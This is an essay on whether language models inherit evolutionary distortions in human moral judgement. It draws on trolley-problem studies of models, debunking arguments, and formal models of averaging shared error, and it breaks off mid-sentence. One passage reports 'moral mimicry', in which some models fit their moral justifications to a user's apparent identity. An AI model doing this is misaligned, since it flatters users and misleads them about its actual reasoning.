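# Do Language Models Inherit the Distortions in Human Moral Judgement?

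## Evolutionary debunking and how a language model comes by its moral judgements

An evolutionary debunking argument is an argument that a moral belief is unjustified because evolution explains why people hold it and evolution does not track moral truth. Philosophers have made such arguments against particular beliefs, such as the belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and against morality as a whole. Large language models learn to make moral judgements from text that people wrote. If evolution distorted the judgements in that text, a model may have learned the distortion, possibly in a stronger or weaker form.

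The trolley problem, a thought experiment from the 1960s, illustrates how evolution's influence on moral judgement can reach a chatbot. A runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. In the switch version, someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one worker instead. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. The number of deaths is the same, yet people judge the push more harshly. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports answers from 70,000 visitors to a website. In the average country, 81% would divert the trolley and 51% would push the man, and in every country more people would divert than push.

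The psychologist Joshua Greene argued in *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* that violence at close quarters is very old, so natural selection had time to build a strong negative response to it, while indirect ways of killing are recent and arouse no such response. Kahane summarises this explanation in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011). People who felt the aversion wrote laws, sermons, crime novels and eventually philosophy textbooks in which the footbridge dilemma is a standard case. Developers trained language models on a great deal of this writing.

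The models now give much the same pair of verdicts. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, put both cases to five models from different companies. All five allowed the diversion, and four forbade the push. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered that pushing the stranger uses him as a "mere means to an end". Only Google's Gemini 3 Flash allowed it, because five lives outweigh one. Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025), in *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, found that seven of eight models would throw the lever and six refused to push, with an earlier Gemini again dissenting. Since language models have no physical aversion to shoving anyone, Neuman and colleagues suggest that they learned the pattern from the way human cultures describe personal force, and that safety training may have reinforced it.

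These comparisons don't settle whether the models are wrong, because neither agreement nor disagreement with a sample of people shows whether a moral judgement is true. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), which compares 13 models with human adults on a six-stage scale of moral reasoning, accordingly uses the human distribution as a diagnostic baseline and makes no claim about moral development. The human baseline also varies between samples. Awad's volunteers chose themselves, and roughly a third were young, college-educated men. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), a study of younger and older adults, 64.61% found the diversion appropriate and 26.92% the push. Gemini's willingness to push would place it in a bare majority of the first sample and a minority of about a quarter in the second.

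### The form of the argument

Kahane lays out a debunking argument as two premises and a conclusion. With *p* standing for some moral claim, such as "pushing is worse than diverting", it runs:

- Causal premise: people believe *p* because they have an intuition that *p*, and evolution explains the intuition.
- Epistemic premise: evolution does not track moral truth.
- Conclusion: people are not justified in believing *p*.

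Kahane calls a way of forming beliefs "off track" if it has no suitable connection to whether they are true, such as tossing a coin to decide what to believe. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) adapts another example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Someone believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that this belief came from a pill designed to produce it. The discovery removes their reason for holding the belief, but doesn't show that the belief is false. Philosophers call information of this kind an undermining defeater.

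So debunking the footbridge intuition shows at most that people are not justified in being confident that pushing is worse. Pushing might still be worse, and showing that it is permissible would take a separate argument.

The causal premise requires more than a cause unrelated to a belief's truth, since every belief has such causes. Kahane suggests that Einstein might never have gone into physics had he been a better musician, but this does not undermine relativity. An off-track cause debunks a belief only if it leaves no room for a truth-tracking one. A person may also start from a bare intuition and later find good reasons for the belief. For example, Immanuel Kant's principle that nobody may treat a person merely as a means would independently support the footbridge verdict, unless belief in the principle grew out of the same intuitions.

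The evidence for the causal premise is mixed in the footbridge case. Awad and colleagues think that a ranking which holds in 42 countries should be explained by basic cognitive processes, not cultural norms. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* objects that they offer no evidence for this. Awad's own data also leave culture a large role, since countries differ a good deal in how much lower they rate the footbridge push, and other data cited in that paper show acceptance of the push rising over recent decades. Evolution may explain the direction of the judgement better than its strength. Kahane concedes that existing evolutionary explanations fall far short of the empirical detail the premise needs, but he thinks it may be enough if one of them is clearly more plausible than a truth-tracking explanation.

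The epistemic premise presupposes moral realism (which Kahane calls "objectivism"), the view that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes. If people's attitudes make moral claims true, there is no independent moral truth that evolution could have failed to track. Dale and Saad add that rejecting realism does not fully protect moral beliefs from debunking. Suppose the moral truths are whatever people would accept after fully informed reflection. If learning the evolutionary origin of a belief would lead them to drop it, that origin still counts against the belief.

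### What selection acted on

Street's (2006) version of the debunking argument, in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, distinguishes fully formed moral judgements, such as "one ought to help those who help you", from basic evaluative tendencies. She uses this term for an unreflective, wordless pull to experience some response as called for. A bird may feel such a pull to feed its chicks, and a chimpanzee to defend its young. Natural selection needs heritable traits, and these tendencies could be heritable, at least for much of human evolutionary history. Fully formed judgements are not inherited, and when people differ over one, the difference probably comes mostly from culture and upbringing.

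On Street's account, selection acted directly on these tendencies long before anyone could put a moral judgement into words. The tendencies later shaped the judgements, so selection's influence on the judgements is indirect and can fail. Culture can produce judgements that differ greatly from the underlying tendency, and people can notice a tendency in themselves and reject it. Street claims that if the tendencies had been very different, the judgements would have been different too, in loosely corresponding ways. If humans had evolved more like lions, males might experience the killing of another male's offspring as called for, and reflective human morality would presumably show the effect.

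Language models have no inherited tendency towards anything on Street's list. They learn from what people wrote after inherited tendencies, culture and reflection had shaped their moral judgements. That writing very probably includes arguments against the footbridge intuition as well as expressions of it.

Realists can answer Street with what she calls the tracking account, the claim that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp moral truths because grasping them was useful. Street instead defends the adaptive link account, which says that moral judgements helped our ancestors by connecting circumstances to responses, as a reflex makes a hand pull back from a hot surface or a Venus flytrap close on an insect. Judging that a favour is a reason to return it connects being helped with helping back. If the biological theory of reciprocal altruism is right, ancestors with that connection left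 more descendants, and would have done so whether or not the judgement was true.

Street treats the two accounts as competing scientific hypotheses. She prefers the adaptive link account because it is clearer, posits no independent moral truths, and better explains why people make these judgements and not others. She also argues that realists cannot simply reply that reasoning has since corrected the errors, because moral reasoning tests some evaluative judgements against others, and the judgements it relies on are contaminated too.

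The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* points out that evolution may not explain every moral belief. If there are knowable moral truths, people may hold some beliefs because they have grasped those truths. The entry's examples are equal human dignity and the duty to relieve suffering among distant strangers. This explanation seems strongest for beliefs like these, which require people to act against their own interests and those of their group. It seems weaker for an aversion to pushing someone, for which it is easy to propose an evolutionary explanation.

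### Which beliefs the arguments target

Local debunking aims at particular moral beliefs and leaves others standing. The usual targets are these:

- The aversion to up-close harm. Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer both attack it; Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, doubts that intuitions have any normative force if they are a "biological residue of our evolutionary history".
- Self-interest. Stuart Rachels and Torin Alter argue that evolution would make people think their own pain and death specially important even with no insight behind the thought. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer turn a similar argument against egoism.
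- In-group favouritism, the tendency to put one's kin and group before outsiders. Dale and Saad count it among the plausible targets. Greene presses the related case of faraway children, whose need moves people less than need close by.
- Retribution, the belief that people who do wrong should suffer for it. Isaac Wiegman tries to debunk it.
- Species membership. François Jaquet traces the belief that humans matter more than other animals to tribalism. Whether such favouritism is a prejudice at all is still in dispute, as Hopster (2019), in *The Speciesism Debate*, notes.

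Global debunking arguments target all moral beliefs at once. Joyce uses one to conclude that moral beliefs are unjustified and that people might keep morality as a useful fiction, while Street uses one to conclude that moral realism is false.

Kahane doubts that a local debunker can limit the argument to the judgements he wants to reject. Singer hopes that impartial concern for everyone's welfare will survive once the evolved biases are gone. But Kahane argues that if evolution debunks concern for one's kin, extending that concern to all of humanity does not justify it. He compares this to a man who counts the blades of grass in his backyard. A friend objects that the backyard is nothing special and that he ought to count all the grass in the world. If counting grass is pointless, counting more of it is pointless too.

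A local debunking argument is about a specific tendency in moral judgement, so a researcher can look for that tendency in a language model's answers. If the argument is global, every moral answer is equally suspect, and comparing the model's answers with people's would not show which ones are bad.

### Where human judgement enters a language model

Developers build a chatbot in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, a network with billions of adjustable numbers processes an enormous collection of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The penalty is −log *q*, where *q* is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, so the penalty is small when *q* is close to 1. An automatic procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over the whole collection. Across many similar passages, the average penalty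 is lowest when the probabilities match how often each continuation occurs.

That formula has no term for truth. If most writers balk at the push, a model predicts well by predicting that they balk, whether or not they are mistaken. Models also seem to pick up moral categories as they learn to predict text. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews work in which researchers could detect such categories in a model's internal activity, especially in its middle layers. This suggests that learning the statistics of text can produce moral abstractions without explicit moral instruction.

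A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Companies combine several fine-tuning methods to turn it into an assistant. The model may learn to imitate example answers. It may also learn from human feedback, in which people compare its outputs and training shifts it towards the ones they prefer. Dale and Saad describe an early success in which a system learned to do a backflip from about a thousand human comparisons, though judging a backflip is far easier than doing one. The feedback may also come from other AI systems. In Anthropic's "constitutional" method, for instance, a model judges answers against principles that people wrote.

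Human moral judgement can enter a model through the pretraining text, and then through the example answers, ratings and written principles used in the later stage of training. Neuman and colleagues think it plausible that a model's familiarity with philosophical positions comes from pretraining, and its caution and explicit worry about harm from the later stage. They present this as an inference because outsiders cannot run the two stages of a commercial model separately.

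In mathematics, a program can check each step of a proof, so training can reward a correct step even where most people would have got it wrong. A model can therefore overcome errors it learned from people. Nobody has a comparable checker for morality. The nearest substitutes are other moral judgements, which also come from people or from models that learned from people.

Facts about training also feature in debunking arguments about consciousness. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) examines arguments that a model's reports of conscious experience are no evidence of consciousness, because training on human descriptions of experience fully explains those reports. The transmission of moral beliefs doesn't depend on whether a model has a mind, because a moral belief, in the sense relevant here, is only a stable disposition to give a moral verdict and act on it. A system could have that disposition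 whether or not it is conscious or understands anything.

### Preservation, amplification and filtering

A distortion is a systematic departure of moral judgement from the moral truth, if there is one, caused by an off-track process. Training could preserve a human distortion at its original strength, amplify it, or filter it, which means reducing or removing it.

Nobody can measure distance from moral truth directly, so researchers have to measure a suspected tendency instead. The simplest way is to compare verdicts on two cases that differ in the suspect feature. A model would count as preserving the tendency if the gap between its verdicts is as large as the human gap, amplifying it if the gap is larger, and filtering it if the gap is smaller. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) provides numbers for the trolley pair. Himmelreich put each case to four OpenAI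 models in four wordings, a hundred times per wording. The model figures below come from the wording that describes the scenario in full.

| Respondents | Would divert | Would push | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, Awad and colleagues | 81% | 51% | 30 |
| People, *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* | 65% | 27% | 38 |
| GPT-4o, Himmelreich | 100% | 0% | 100 |
| o3, Himmelreich | 94% | 43% | 51 |
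| o3-mini, Himmelreich | 100% | 71% | 29 |

The response rates do not reliably show that GPT-4o amplifies the human tendency, that o3-mini preserves it, or that a model like Gemini, which endorses both actions, has filtered it out. A hundred runs of one model are not equivalent to answers from a hundred people. One person who firmly opposed the push would also say no all hundred times, without being more averse to it than other people who oppose it. Refusals make the rates harder to interpret too, since o3 declined to answer 30% of the time in the footbridge case.

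Wording matters even more. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, shows a gap of 100 points when the prompt describes the scene and asks what the user should do, but a gap of 8 when it asks whether the act is morally permissible. A gap that varies this much is hard to count as a stable disposition. GPT-4o's rejection of the push is a better candidate, because it never endorsed pushing under any of the four wordings. Its answers on the lever were less steady. The share of yes answers to the same prompt fell from 30% to 14% in nine days. Himmelreich suspects that a change in the company's safety filters caused the drop.

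The pair of cases also has to isolate the right feature, but the switch and footbridge cases differ in two respects. Pushing the man takes personal force, which *Pushing moral buttons* (2009) defines as force that the agent's own muscles generate, and Greene's evolutionary story is about this force. Pushing him also uses his death as the means of saving the five, whereas the death on the side track is a side effect, and Kant's principle is about this second difference.

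A third version, the loop, helps to separate the effect of using a death as a means from the effect of physical force. In this version, someone diverts the trolley onto a track where one worker's body will stop it. The death seems to be a means, though not everyone agrees, but no one pushes the worker. Awad's participants endorsed the sacrifice at 72%. Of the 30-point drop in endorsement from switch to footbridge, 9 points therefore fall between switch and loop, and 21 between loop and footbridge, which adds the force.

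Madur's models split on the loop case. With their reasoning modes off or at the lowest setting, Claude and GPT-5.5 forbade both the loop and the push, as a principle against using people as means would require. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5 allowed the loop and forbade only the push. Yet both defended the refusal to push on the grounds that pushing treats the man merely as a means, a reason that seems to rule out the loop too. Their verdicts fit a rule against physical force better than they fit the principle they gave. This is one scenario with three samples per model, and Madur thinks the classic dilemmas are almost certainly in the training data, so the models may be repeating a familiar discussion. Still, the split illustrates how the same answer on the footbridge can come from a tendency that debunkers attack or from a principle that they would have to attack separately.

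Filtering should shrink a model's response to the suspect feature and leave its responses to features that nobody wants to debunk, such as the number of deaths, unchanged. The other responses need checking because a model that answered at random, or one that no longer took account of how people die, would also show no gap between the cases.

A clean measurement gives only the size of a tendency. Calling that tendency a distortion requires a successful debunking argument. If Greene and Singer are right about up-close harm, GPT-4o has magnified a human error. If the defenders of the footbridge verdict are right, GPT-4o's judgements reflect a moral truth more strongly than people's do, and Gemini's fail to reflect it. Even if the debunking argument works for people, it may not apply to a model, which has no evolutionary ancestors.

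## Does the debunking of a human belief carry over to a model that learned it?

An evolutionary debunking argument can reach a model's moral beliefs only through the people who wrote the training text. It would have to show that a fault in a human belief passes into the text and from there into the model. With *B* standing for some moral belief, this inheritance argument runs:

1. People hold *B* because of an off-track process.
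2. Text expresses *B* because people hold it.
3. The model holds *B* because the text expresses it.
4. Nothing between the people and the model's verdict tracks moral truth.
5. So the model's belief in *B* is off track too.

In a passage Kahane quotes, Charles Darwin wrote that if humans had evolved to live more like bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Their laws and novels would presumably describe the killing as a duty. A model trained on those texts by today's methods would describe it that way too.

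Dependence on text doesn't by itself make a model's beliefs unreliable. A model trained on wrong sums would get sums wrong, but that doesn't make a model's belief that 2 + 2 = 4 unreliable. Most of the sums that people write down are right, because the writers worked them out. The inheritance argument succeeds only if moral text has no such source of accuracy and the model doesn't acquire one during training.

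Much therefore depends on how far evolution explains *B* in people. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* casts doubt on the evolutionary hypotheses of both Street and Joyce. Kahane points out that Street's description of human values as "thoroughly saturated with evolutionary influence" could mean that evolution shaped all, most or only many of them. If it shaped only some, and those to different degrees, he thinks people should lower their confidence in each belief in proportion to that influence. A model's belief would then lose only as much support as the human belief does.

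### Good reasons for a belief with a bad origin

A belief that began off track can still rest on good reasons that someone found later. Kahane's example is the hypothesis that Karl Marx's theory of alienation came from a painful skin disease that supposedly causes self-loathing. Even if the disease gave Marx the idea, it may have led him to look for good reasons, and he may have kept believing the theory because of them. Kahane calls this post hoc justification, in contrast to post hoc rationalisation, in which the off-track influence also shapes the supposed reasons.

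A writer who recoils from pushing someone off the footbridge may go on to find a sound argument against it, or may only rationalize that reaction, and the two can look the same on the page. A model learns verdicts and arguments together from texts of both kinds, so it may never have held the verdict without the arguments. Whether the debunking carries over depends on whether the arguments sustain the model's verdict, meaning that the model would change its verdict if they stopped applying.

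Some evidence suggests that models' stated reasons often don't produce their verdicts. Two of the models in Madur's trolley comparison gave a reason for rejecting the push but did not apply it to the loop case. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* reports that some of its 13 models justified their choices with reasoning from the top of the six-stage scale but chose actions that belong to lower stages. All 13 also reasoned at much the same stage from one dilemma to the next, which people do not. This uniformity suggests that the high-stage reasons don't produce the verdicts, although a person with one firmly held principle might show it too.

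The model's verdict may be justified even if the reasons don't sustain it, just as someone can remember a theorem after forgetting its proof. If good reasons sustained *B* in the people who wrote about it, premise 1 is false, and the model has copied a well-supported belief without the reasons that support it. If those reasons were rationalisations, the model has copied them along with the belief, and can make the belief look better supported than it is.

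People and models have no further reasons for some beliefs. Kahane finds it hard to see how any independent principle could support the belief that pain is bad in itself. People have the intuition that it is, and if a debunker discredits that intuition, nothing else supports the belief.

### Ultimate and proximate causes

Biologists distinguish the ultimate causes of a trait, which lie in the evolutionary history of the species, from its proximate causes, which act within an individual's lifetime. In *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics*, Mogensen (2014) accuses many debunkers of confusing the two. They notice that moral truth played no part in making a belief useful to our ancestors, and infer that moral truth plays no part in explaining the belief at all.

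Mogensen answers that moral beliefs could have spread because they were useful, while each person formed them by recognising that certain acts are right or wrong. He imagines an island where a spear-maker named Giol reshapes a spearpoint because he finds the new shape beautiful. The shape also happens to be unusually deadly, so Giol's people conquer their neighbours. Ten generations later, all the islanders descend from Giol's people, and craftsmen still make the spearpoint this way because they find it beautiful. Its beauty is a large part of why each craftsman makes it, although beauty had nothing to do with the design's success.

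Mogensen's thesis defends a different debunking argument, based on accidents of ancestry. For example, whales have horizontal tails, unlike fish, because they descend from land mammals that ran by flexing their spines up and down. A horizontal tail gives them no special advantage in the water. Mogensen thinks that moral beliefs lose justification if they reflect similarly arbitrary facts about human descent. A model that learned its morality from human writing would presumably share this problem.

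Levy and Levy (2016), in *The Debunking Challenge to Realism*, argue that ultimate causes are evidence about proximate ones, though they accept that the first don't entail anything about the second. For example, if a bird called Swainson's thrush began migrating when the climates of North and Central America differed much less than they do now, it is unlikely to follow a rigid programme to fly south and back, and more likely to respond to differences in climate.

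Levy and Levy rebuild the debunking argument along these lines. Selection would not have favoured a capacity to track moral truth, so our ancestors' moral beliefs were generally off track. We inherited our ways of forming moral beliefs from them, so our moral beliefs are probably off track too. Mogensen could still object that our ancestors might have had such a capacity for some other reason, as Giol's people had their taste in spearpoints. But it would be remarkable if they had acquired a reliable capacity to recognise moral truth by accident.

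The rebuilt argument also depends on how rigid the inheritance is. Levy and Levy point out that evolved traits often vary with the environment. A fruit fly's eye normally has about 1,000 light-receptor cells, but it has 1,100 if the fly develops at 15°C and 750 at 30°C. Moral judgement may be at least as flexible, and in the right environment people may revise their judgements towards the truth.

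One can also object to Mogensen's contrast between ultimate and proximate causes. If they are complementary parts of one explanation, pointing to the proximate cause does not protect a belief from what the ultimate cause implies. Haig (2013), in *Proximate and ultimate causes*, argues that biologists use the terms both to separate historical causes from immediate ones and to separate a trait's adaptive function from the mechanism behind it. Haig recommends giving up "ultimate cause" because it is ambiguous.

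Training is a historical cause of a model's answers, but it is also a proximate cause in the biologists' sense, because it acted on the network itself, as upbringing acts on a child. A debunker therefore doesn't have to argue from a model's ancestors to the model.

This difference matters because of another objection to debunking human beliefs. *The Real Problem with Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* argues that natural selection explains why the world contains people with certain beliefs, but not how any of those people came to hold them. Suppose a school admits only children who can read at third-grade level. The admissions rule explains why everyone in a classroom can read at that level, but not how one of the children, Katie, learned to read. Joyce's pill, by contrast, causes the belief in the person who takes it. If natural selection works like the admissions rule, each person may still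 have reached their moral beliefs in a respectable way.

Training works like the pill because it alters an individual network until that network gives the verdicts it does. A process that only selects who gets to write can therefore shape what a model believes. Kahane mentions Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give people whatever pleasant experiences they liked. Philosophers generally agree that the thought experiment refutes hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good for people. The philosopher Tim Mulgan observes that many undergraduates are unconvinced and that few of these become professional philosophers.

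Selection of this kind helps to explain why a model that learned from philosophers' books would reject hedonism, although it doesn't explain how any particular philosopher came to reject it. The objection could therefore successfully defend people's beliefs but not a model's. If evolution had selected the authors without regard to moral truth, that selection would be among the causes of the model's belief, even if each author had reasoned well.

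Something like Mogensen's gap remains for models, because knowing that training keeps whatever predicts text well doesn't tell us how a network arrives at its verdicts. *Deflating Deflationism* makes a similar point about reasoning. Predicting the next piece of text covers many different tasks. Completing "2 + 2 =", for example, is an arithmetic task, and a network might do it by learning to add. Perhaps a network could likewise predict moral text by learning to recognise moral truth.

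But recognising the truth helps a model predict text only where the writers recognised it too. If most of them made the same mistake, training favours a network that reproduces it. Averaging over many writers would cancel random errors, but not an error that most of them share. Fine-tuning could correct such an error if the raters, or the people who draft a model's written principles, judge better than the writers did. They may, since they have time to reflect, though Street's doubts about moral reasoning would apply to them too.

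### What a faithful copier inherits

Copying preserves accuracy as well as error. If someone copies a railway timetable correctly, the copy is as accurate as the original, even if they know nothing about trains. Similarly, if people answered 70% of some set of moral questions correctly, a model that always gave the same answers would also get 70% right.

Facts about training don't debunk a model's moral beliefs on their own. Street's argument against realism may seem to show that they do, because she says it applies to any cause, not just evolution, that shapes moral judgements extensively and explains them better than their truth does. Training text seems to be such a cause, since one can explain how it produced a verdict without mentioning moral truth. But one can also explain how an atlas led someone to believe that Lima is on the Pacific coast without mentioning where Lima is. Whether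 that belief tracks the truth depends on how the mapmakers got their information, and the same goes for a model's moral beliefs and the people it learned them from.

Debunkers often argue that people would hold their moral beliefs even if those beliefs were false. Mogensen explains why this is hard to establish. Moral facts depend on other facts, so if Muammar Gaddafi had not been evil, he would have lived differently, perhaps working for child literacy and never ruling Libya. People would then not have thought him evil. They would also have written different things about him, and a model that learned from their writing would have judged him differently.

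So people and models can both respond to the facts that a moral standard treats as important, and the debunker must be challenging the standard itself. To test a standard in the same way, we would have to imagine a world where, for example, cruelty was not wrong but everything else was the same. Many philosophers think such a world is impossible, and they disagree about how to judge claims about what would be true if something impossible were the case.

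Some realists accept that evolution did not select for true moral beliefs but deny that this makes the beliefs unreliable. In *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, Enoch (2010) thinks the strongest challenge to realism is to explain why people's beliefs match the independent truths. His answer is a third factor that accounts for both. Selection favoured beliefs that helped people to survive. If survival is at least somewhat good, many beliefs that promote it will be true, such as the belief that parents ought to look after their children. This would explain the match even though the truths didn't cause the beliefs.

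If this defence works for people, it also works for a model that learned its moral beliefs from their writing. The model needs no evolutionary history of its own, because its beliefs would match the moral truths by matching the writers' beliefs.

Beliefs about oneself are an exception. A person's belief that their own survival matters is about a human life, and Enoch's explanation covers it. If a model learned to produce the same sentence about itself, its belief would be about a different kind of thing, and the explanation would not support it. A model could learn the general belief that human survival matters without this problem.

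Third-factor explanations start from a moral claim, in this case that survival is good, and a debunker will ask what justifies that claim. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, tries to avoid settling such a claim first. Street argues that realists must either deny that selection had any relation to moral truth or assert that it had one. Skarsaune argues that realists can defend one of these options if a certain normative claim is true and the other if it is false. He concludes that, either way, Street's dilemma adds nothing to the difficulties realists already had in explaining moral knowledge.

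Klenk (2017), in *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat Due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?*, argues that Andrew Moon's version of the third-factor reply works only given externalism about defeaters, the view that whether new information undermines a belief can depend on facts outside the believer's own perspective. Suppose that someone relies on a model's moral advice and then learns that the advice reflects evolved human tendencies. If human moral beliefs do in fact match the truth, an externalist can say that the person still has grounds for relying on the advice. An internalist will say that, even if the advice happens to be right, the person has lost those grounds unless they have some reason to think that human moral beliefs match the truth.

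### If moral truth depends on attitudes

The inheritance argument, like the debunking of human beliefs, assumes moral realism. Kahane concludes that Greene and Singer's arguments give opponents of utilitarianism who reject realism, such as Bernard Williams, no reason to change their minds.

Street uses constructivism as her example of a view that avoids the problem. On this view, someone has a reason to do something if they would judge that they do in reflective equilibrium, after adjusting their particular judgements and general principles until these fit together. People can still be wrong about their reasons. For example, a man who thinks he has reason to treat outsiders worse is mistaken if he would give up that judgement on reflection. But his starting attitudes are not undermined because evolution supplied many of them, since constructivism holds that there is no independent truth against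 which to measure them.

This definition always refers to a particular agent's attitudes, so whether a model's advice is right depends on whose attitudes those are. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she ought to put her family before strangers in greater need. On the constructivist view, the right answer depends on what she would accept after reflection. A model that has copied the people who wrote its training text gives the answer they would give, whether or not they had reflected on it. If her view after reflection would differ from theirs, the model's advice is wrong, even if it copied them accurately.

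*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* describes earlier evidence of "moral mimicry", in which some models fit their justifications to the user's apparent identity. This may bring the advice closer to what people like the user usually say, but those people could also be wrong about the user's considered view.

The relevant attitudes might instead be the model's own, if a stable disposition to give moral verdicts counts as an attitude. Training would then have supplied the model's starting attitudes, as evolution and upbringing supplied people's, and a constructivist could not object to their origin. A verdict would be right if it held up against the model's other judgements. But it would be right about what the model has reason to do, and the woman asked what she has reason to do. The two answers would agree if reflection led every agent to the same judgements, but Street's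 definition does not guarantee that.

So a constructivist has less reason than a realist to worry that evolution shaped the attitudes in the text. The constructivist's worry is that a model will apply those attitudes to people who don't share them, or preserve attitudes that the writers would have dropped on reflection.

### Describing a moral view and holding one

"Most people think that pushing the man is worse than diverting the trolley" is a claim about people. A model can learn it from text by a process that tracks its truth, because what people think affects what they write, and the model learns from what they write. Evolution may explain why people have this attitude, but that doesn't undermine the claim that they have it. The model can still get the claim wrong for reasons unrelated to the debunking argument, such as training on too much text by unrepresentative people.

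The inheritance argument applies to a moral verdict, such as "pushing the man is worse than diverting the trolley", only if the model itself holds that verdict. The wording of an answer doesn't always show whether it does. A museum guide explaining a religion may say that eating pork is forbidden without following that religion. A model may likewise say that something is wrong when it is only reporting a common opinion or continuing in the style of the conversation.

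A better test of belief is whether the model gives the same verdict to different people and acts on it. *Deflating Deflationism* defends attributing beliefs to models in a similarly undemanding sense.

Much of what models say about morality may not pass the test. A model that changes its justifications to suit the user may be describing what people like that user tend to think. *Tracing Moral Foundations* also describes findings of "moral hypocrisy", a gap between the abstract principles that models endorse and their judgements about concrete cases. When a model states a principle but doesn't apply it, it may only know that people hold that principle. The moral categories that researchers detect inside models don't show that the models hold moral views, because a model also needs such categories to describe the views of others.

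A model could also move from describing to judging, by treating nearly everyone's belief that something is wrong as evidence that it is wrong. Derek Parfit discussed a similar inference about pain, in a passage Kahane quotes. People would rather have a greater pain behind them than a lesser one still to come, and this preference has an obvious evolutionary explanation. Parfit thought the explanation leaves open whether the preference is justified. But it does mean that no one can defend the preference by pointing out that everybody has it, because everybody would have it even if it were unjustified.

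Kahane thinks that Parfit concedes too little to the debunker. He argues that when only an intuition supports a belief, explaining the intuition away can remove the justification for the belief. But even Parfit's weaker claim threatens the judgements of a model that relies on agreement. People who can't appeal to agreement may still have other reasons for their view, but if a model called something wrong only because most writers do, its judgement would be left without support.

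## What copying and averaging do to a shared error

Averaging over many writers cancels their random errors but not an error that most of them share. Simple formal models show how much a shared error affects a language model that copies people's judgements, averages them or favours the majority.

### Averaging many judgements

Suppose there is a true answer to how wrong an act is, on a scale from 0 to 100. A person's judgement is then

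judgement = truth + *b* + noise

where *b* is an error that everyone shares and the noise is an error peculiar to that person. The noise is zero on average, has a standard deviation of σ, and is unrelated from one person to the next. If evolution makes everybody judge the act 3 points too harshly, *b* is 3.

The average of *n* people's judgements is off by *b* plus the average of their noise. Squaring that sum gives *b*², a cross term that is zero on average, and the square of the average noise, which has an expected value of σ²/*n*. So the expected squared error of the average is *b*² + σ²/*n*.

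With *b* = 3 and σ = 4, one person's expected squared error is 9 + 16 = 25. It falls to 10.6 for the average of ten people and about 9.02 for the average of 1,000, but never below 9, however many people are averaged. The shared error accounts for 36% of one person's expected squared error and 99.8% of that for the average of 1,000.

In the standard example of successful averaging, *b* was close to zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) recounts how, at a cattle fair in 1906, Francis Galton collected guesses of the slaughtering weight of an ox. The middle guess was within 0.8% of the right answer. Some people guessed too high and others too low, and apparently nothing pushed them all the same way. The entry calls the assumption of unbiased guesses essential to such results, and also suspicious.

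A model that answered like one randomly chosen writer would keep both kinds of error. A model that gave the average judgement would be more accurate, but would still judge the act 3 points too harshly, because averaging numerical judgements preserves an error the writers share.

Averaging can amplify the distortion when the answer has to be yes or no. Suppose an act is exactly on the borderline, so that people without the shared error would forbid it half the time. If the noise follows a bell curve, a person with the 3-point error forbids it 77% of the time. Averaging ten such people's judgements leaves the error the same size but reduces the noise, so the average falls on the forbidding side 99% of the time.

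People also share some errors only with others in their culture. Suppose that half of the noise variance of 16 comes from culture, and that 1,000 writers come in equal numbers from four cultures whose errors are unrelated. The expected squared error is then 9 + 8/4 + 8/1,000, or about 11.01. Adding a million writers from the same four cultures would lower it by less than 0.01, while drawing the writers from eight cultures would lower it by 1. If the 9 comes from a tendency that all humans inherit, adding more cultures would not remove it.

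### Majorities that are usually wrong

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem about majority votes on yes-or-no questions. Suppose each voter is right with the same probability *p*, *p* is greater than one half, and the voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Then the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 as the (odd) number of voters grows. In a very large group, the share of correct votes will almost certainly be close to *p*, and so above one half.

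By the same reasoning, if *p* is below one half, the share of correct votes settles below one half, and a larger group is more likely to be wrong.

| Chance that each voter is right | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 98% |
| 40% | 25% | 2% |

Voters who never influence one another may still fail the independence condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that common causes, such as shared evidence or a shared language, make people right or wrong together. A shared evolutionary past would be another such cause. Two writers who have never read each other may both recoil from pushing the man off the footbridge because they inherited the same aversion.

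A later theorem by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann allows for common causes by letting people's competence depend on the circumstances. Some circumstances lead people towards the truth and others mislead them. The majority in a very large group is right about as often as the circumstances are favourable, so it can still be wrong.

For example, suppose that inherited tendencies help people with 70% of moral questions and mislead them on the other 30%. If each person is right 60% of the time on the first group and 40% of the time on the second, each is right on 54% of all the questions. A majority vote of 101 people is right on about 69% of all the questions, but on only 2% of the misleading ones. A model that followed the majority would look like a better moral judge than the people it learned from, but it would make the errors that debunkers worry about more often than they do.

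All of these theorems assume that a question has a correct answer independent of the vote. According to the entry, that answer could be a moral fact of the kind constructivists accept, provided that society had settled it before the vote, so the theorems don't require moral realism.

### Sampling temperature

A language model has no step at which it counts votes. A program draws each continuation at random, using the probabilities that the model assigns. The program's user or developer can adjust the draw with a setting called temperature, *T*. The program raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1:

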